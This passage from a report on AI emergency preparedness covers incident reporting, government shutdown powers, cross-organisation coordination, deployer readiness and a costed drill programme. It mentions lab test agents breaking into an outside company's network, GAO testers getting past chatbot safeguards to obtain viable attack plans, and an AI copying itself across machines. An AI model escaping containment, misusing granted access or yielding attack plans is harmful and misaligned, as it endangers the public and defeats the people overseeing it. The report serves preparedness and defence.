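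Labs should also rehearse reporting incidents. With a 24-hour deadline, someone has to judge how dangerous an incident is while colleagues are still containing it. In a one-hour drill, the duty lawyer and an engineer could receive incomplete facts from a past incident, decide which deadlines apply and draft the report. They should practise writing "we don't know yet", because waiting for a complete account could make the report late.

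### Who leads in a government

A government has to decide whether the public is in danger, which agency takes charge, and whether to use its legal powers against a company that won't stop. The officials who make these decisions must be able to act on a report with few details from a company that knows much more than they do.

In California, that report would go to the Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, it would go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, warns that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. For major cyberattacks, a 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of the investigation and what is now CISA in charge of helping victims. This division would help if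 an agent broke into a company, but it would help less if the agent misused access that its owner had given it.

The power to order a shutdown is clearest in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine providers that don't comply. But this power covers only models on the market, and most of the publicised incidents of 2026 began in tests. It also suits a slow investigation better than an emergency outside working hours.

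Britain would probably have to rely on general powers. Its science department keeps the AI risk register and would be the natural lead, with the Cabinet Office coordinating other departments in a severe crisis. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, but only if they can show that the situation threatens serious damage. They might struggle to show this for a suspected loss of control with no visible victims.

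Besides the legal problem, American officials who ordered a model shut down might have to rely on its developer to tell them where it is running. The Future Society points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

China has gone furthest in including AI in emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and apply the four phases of Chinese emergency law, from prevention to recovery. A severity scale could help officials agree on what counts as a crisis. European officials in RAND's exercises lost time because they had no agreed threshold. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies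 underdeveloped, and say its current rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. China's Cybersecurity Law requires regular drills only of operators of critical information infrastructure, which need not include AI labs.

Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems. In *AI incident reporting* (2024), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged Britain to set up a reporting system and build the capacity to investigate and respond to incidents. The Future Society works with American officials to test how existing AI laws would handle a national security crisis.

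A government could test part of this in a weekend. An organiser sends an invented incident report, marked as a drill, to the official reporting address on a Saturday night and times how long it takes to reach somebody who can act on it. A second official then has to name the lead agency and find the legal basis for an order. If the report sits unread until Monday, the address may not be monitored at weekends.

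### The coordination gap

Even well-prepared organisations can get in one another's way if each has planned alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together. Mengesha attributes this neglect to economics, because a lab bears the cost of slowing down or keeping staff on standby while the benefits spread across society.

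Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a climate catastrophe by contributing enough money between them. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes. An AI lab that doesn't know what its competitors would do in an emergency has a similar reason to hold back from cooperating.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and each organisation would file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and which resources it would commit. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. It could reward good plans, for instance with eligibility for government contracts, and an organisation that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond. A basic version would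 need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises.

The July incident partly supports the case for a public registry of response plans. If OpenAI had filed a plan to search its own tests whenever an outsider reported an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, somebody would have had a reason to look on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The link was not discovered until 20 July. But a registry would not have fixed the failure to share information inside OpenAI.

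Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans they can't or won't carry out, and that the registry could create false confidence. Tabletop exercises may not expose such plans, so the authority could also pick one step from a filed plan at random and ask the organisation to carry it out that day. For example, a cloud provider that has promised to isolate a customer's machines within an hour could do so with a test account.

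### AI-generated attack plans and first responders

Some AI emergencies would reach the police and fire service before anyone knew that AI was involved. *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, which GAO released on 18 November 2026, describes how its testers prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. Two produced information for bombings intended to cause mass casualties and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

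The testers checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. Nobody carried the plans out, and an attack requires more than a plan. GAO also noted that the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. Carey (2026), on the trade site FireRescue1, linked the findings to first responders' preparedness and reported that a senator plans a hearing in January.

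Firefighters and paramedics would respond to a bombing planned with a chatbot much as they would to any other bombing, so most of their existing training should carry over. The change is larger for the police because, if planning takes only hours, they have less time to notice it, and the clearest warning may be a blocked request on an AI company's servers. Labs and police forces should therefore rehearse contacting each other. The lab's staff would have to decide when a user's requests justify calling the police, and the police would have to reach someone at the lab at night who can lawfully preserve the account's records. Most users who trigger a safeguard are presumably not planning an attack, so the exercise should include an innocent user, such as a novelist.

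### Deployers

A bank or hospital can't repair a supplier's model, but it alone can decide whether to stop relying on the model and how to keep serving people without it. The reporting laws described above apply mainly to developers, so a deployer may have to use its contract with the supplier to get a 24-hour emergency contact, a minimum period for keeping logs and permission to hold drills.

Staff also need records to work manually. If they switch off an appointment system that holds the only list of patients, they can't phone those patients. The deployer should save the next few days' essential records somewhere the AI system can't alter, and managers should decide beforehand which work can wait. Staff can then practise for an hour with yesterday's saved list to check that it is usable, which costs much less than a full day of manual operation.

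To practise reaching the supplier, an employee calls the emergency number at night, explains that it is a drill, and asks whether the supplier can halt the deployer's agent without affecting other customers, whether it can preserve the logs now, and who may approve a restart. The employee times how long it takes to reach a person with the authority to answer, not how long a call centre takes to open a ticket.

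Evidence can be lost while everyone is trying to restore the service. If a supplier deletes logs after 30 days and an agent misbehaves for six weeks before anyone notices, the logs from the first 12 days are already gone. Staff should copy what remains before any reset, as in the hospital exercise. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also stresses records that investigators can audit, and warns that AI agents complicate forensic work. In a drill, one employee can copy the records of a harmless test agent, and a colleague can then use the copy to try to reconstruct what the agent did.

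A dental practice with six employees won't do all this, but it can keep one sheet of paper with the supplier's number, tomorrow's appointments and instructions for disconnecting the AI system, and try using the sheet once a year.

### A twelve-month programme for one lab team

This invented programme is for 12 people who take turns on call at an AI lab. Each month, every responder does a 20-minute drill at the start of a shift. In the first ten minutes, they always halt a harmless workload, revoke its credentials and check that nothing is still running. They spend the other ten minutes on a step that changes each month.

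| Month | Changing step in the short drill | Larger exercise |
|---|---|---|
| January | Find every copy of one model | Tabletop: a test agent enters an outside company's network |
| February | Reach the person who can approve a restart | |
| March | Copy an agent's logs and memory | |
| April | Cut the network for a whole class of tests | Tabletop: someone has stolen a model |
| May | Draft a report to a regulator | |
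| June | Look for accounts that nobody authorised | Red team drill: a person misuses an agent's real credentials on a copied system |
| July | Decide whether to call the police about a user | Tabletop: users bypass a public model's safeguards |
| August | Investigate an old alert without AI help | |
| September | Answer a call from a stranger who reports an attack | Joint exercise with an outside company and a government agency |
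| October | Halt a workload when the usual controls are down | Tabletop: an alarming event turns out to be harmless |
| November | Retest a correction from the red team drill | |
| December | Repeat January's search with new copies | |

In the joint exercise, the lab, the company and the agency each receive only part of the evidence. The red team drill is unannounced.

| Activity | How the hours add up | Staff hours a year | Basis for the interval |
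|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly drills | 4 hours for the team and 2 for preparation each month | 72 | Partly evidence |
| Quarterly tabletops | Two 2-hour sessions with 10 people each, and 30 hours of preparation | 280 | Judgement |
| Red team drill | 60 for the control group, 80 for the testers, 36 for responders, 24 for the review | 200 | Judgement |
| Joint exercise | 10 people for 4 hours, and 80 hours of planning | 120 | Judgement |
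| Corrections and retests | 10 corrections at 12 hours each | 120 | Judgement |
| Total | | 792 | |

Only the monthly interval is supported by a trial, and that trial was about CPR. Using the same interval for halting a workload assumes that people forget that skill at a similar rate. Research on pilots supports varying the tabletop scenarios, but not the quarterly schedule. In 2023, OpenAI gave no evidence for its yearly minimum. After a year, the lab should replace these guesses with intervals based on its own results, and drill more often on any step that responders keep getting wrong.

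Each tabletop runs twice so that half the team can stay on call. The 792 hours are a bit less than half of one employee's working year. At $200 an hour, they cost about $158,000, not counting the partners' time or any new software the corrections require. If the lab can afford only half of this, it should keep the monthly drills, which take the fewest hours and have the best evidence behind them.

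### Would prevention be a better use of the money?

A critic could accept all these figures and still prefer to spend the $158,000 on stronger isolation for the lab's tests. If OpenAI's agents had never reached the internet, nobody would have needed to contain them. A technical barrier also works at night and doesn't depend on anyone remembering their training. Zhang and colleagues compare the choice to fire safety and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Even Mengesha grants that prevention has the higher expected value when human survival is at stake.

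Both kinds of spending reduce the same expected loss, which is the chance of an emergency multiplied by the damage it does. If a lab expects a $50 million emergency once every five years, its expected loss is $10 million a year. The programme pays for itself if it reduces that loss by about 1.6%, either by speeding up containment or by helping the lab find and fix faults. That reduction seems modest, although nobody has measured how much such a programme reduces losses from AI incidents.

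But the case for drills weakens as prevention improves. If better isolation reduced the rate to one emergency in 50 years, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, and the programme would have to cut that by about 16% to break even. A lab with a cheap, reliable preventive fix should therefore make it first. More practice would not have helped OpenAI's staff during the July breach, because they received no alert.

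The critic is also right about emergencies that nobody could contain once they began. If an AI system had already copied itself to thousands of machines around the world, a well-rehearsed shutdown at the lab might achieve very little. For that danger, most of the money should go to prevention and early detection.

For smaller emergencies, a lab has to decide whether to spend its next $158,000 on prevention or on drills. Prevention has already failed at several labs with large security budgets, and GAO's testers got past the safeguards of four leading AI platforms. Once a lab has made the cheap fixes, another half an employee's time is unlikely to make its barriers perfect, but it could give 12 people regular practice in responding when a barrier fails. Drills also show which barriers need repair, which helps the lab direct its prevention budget.
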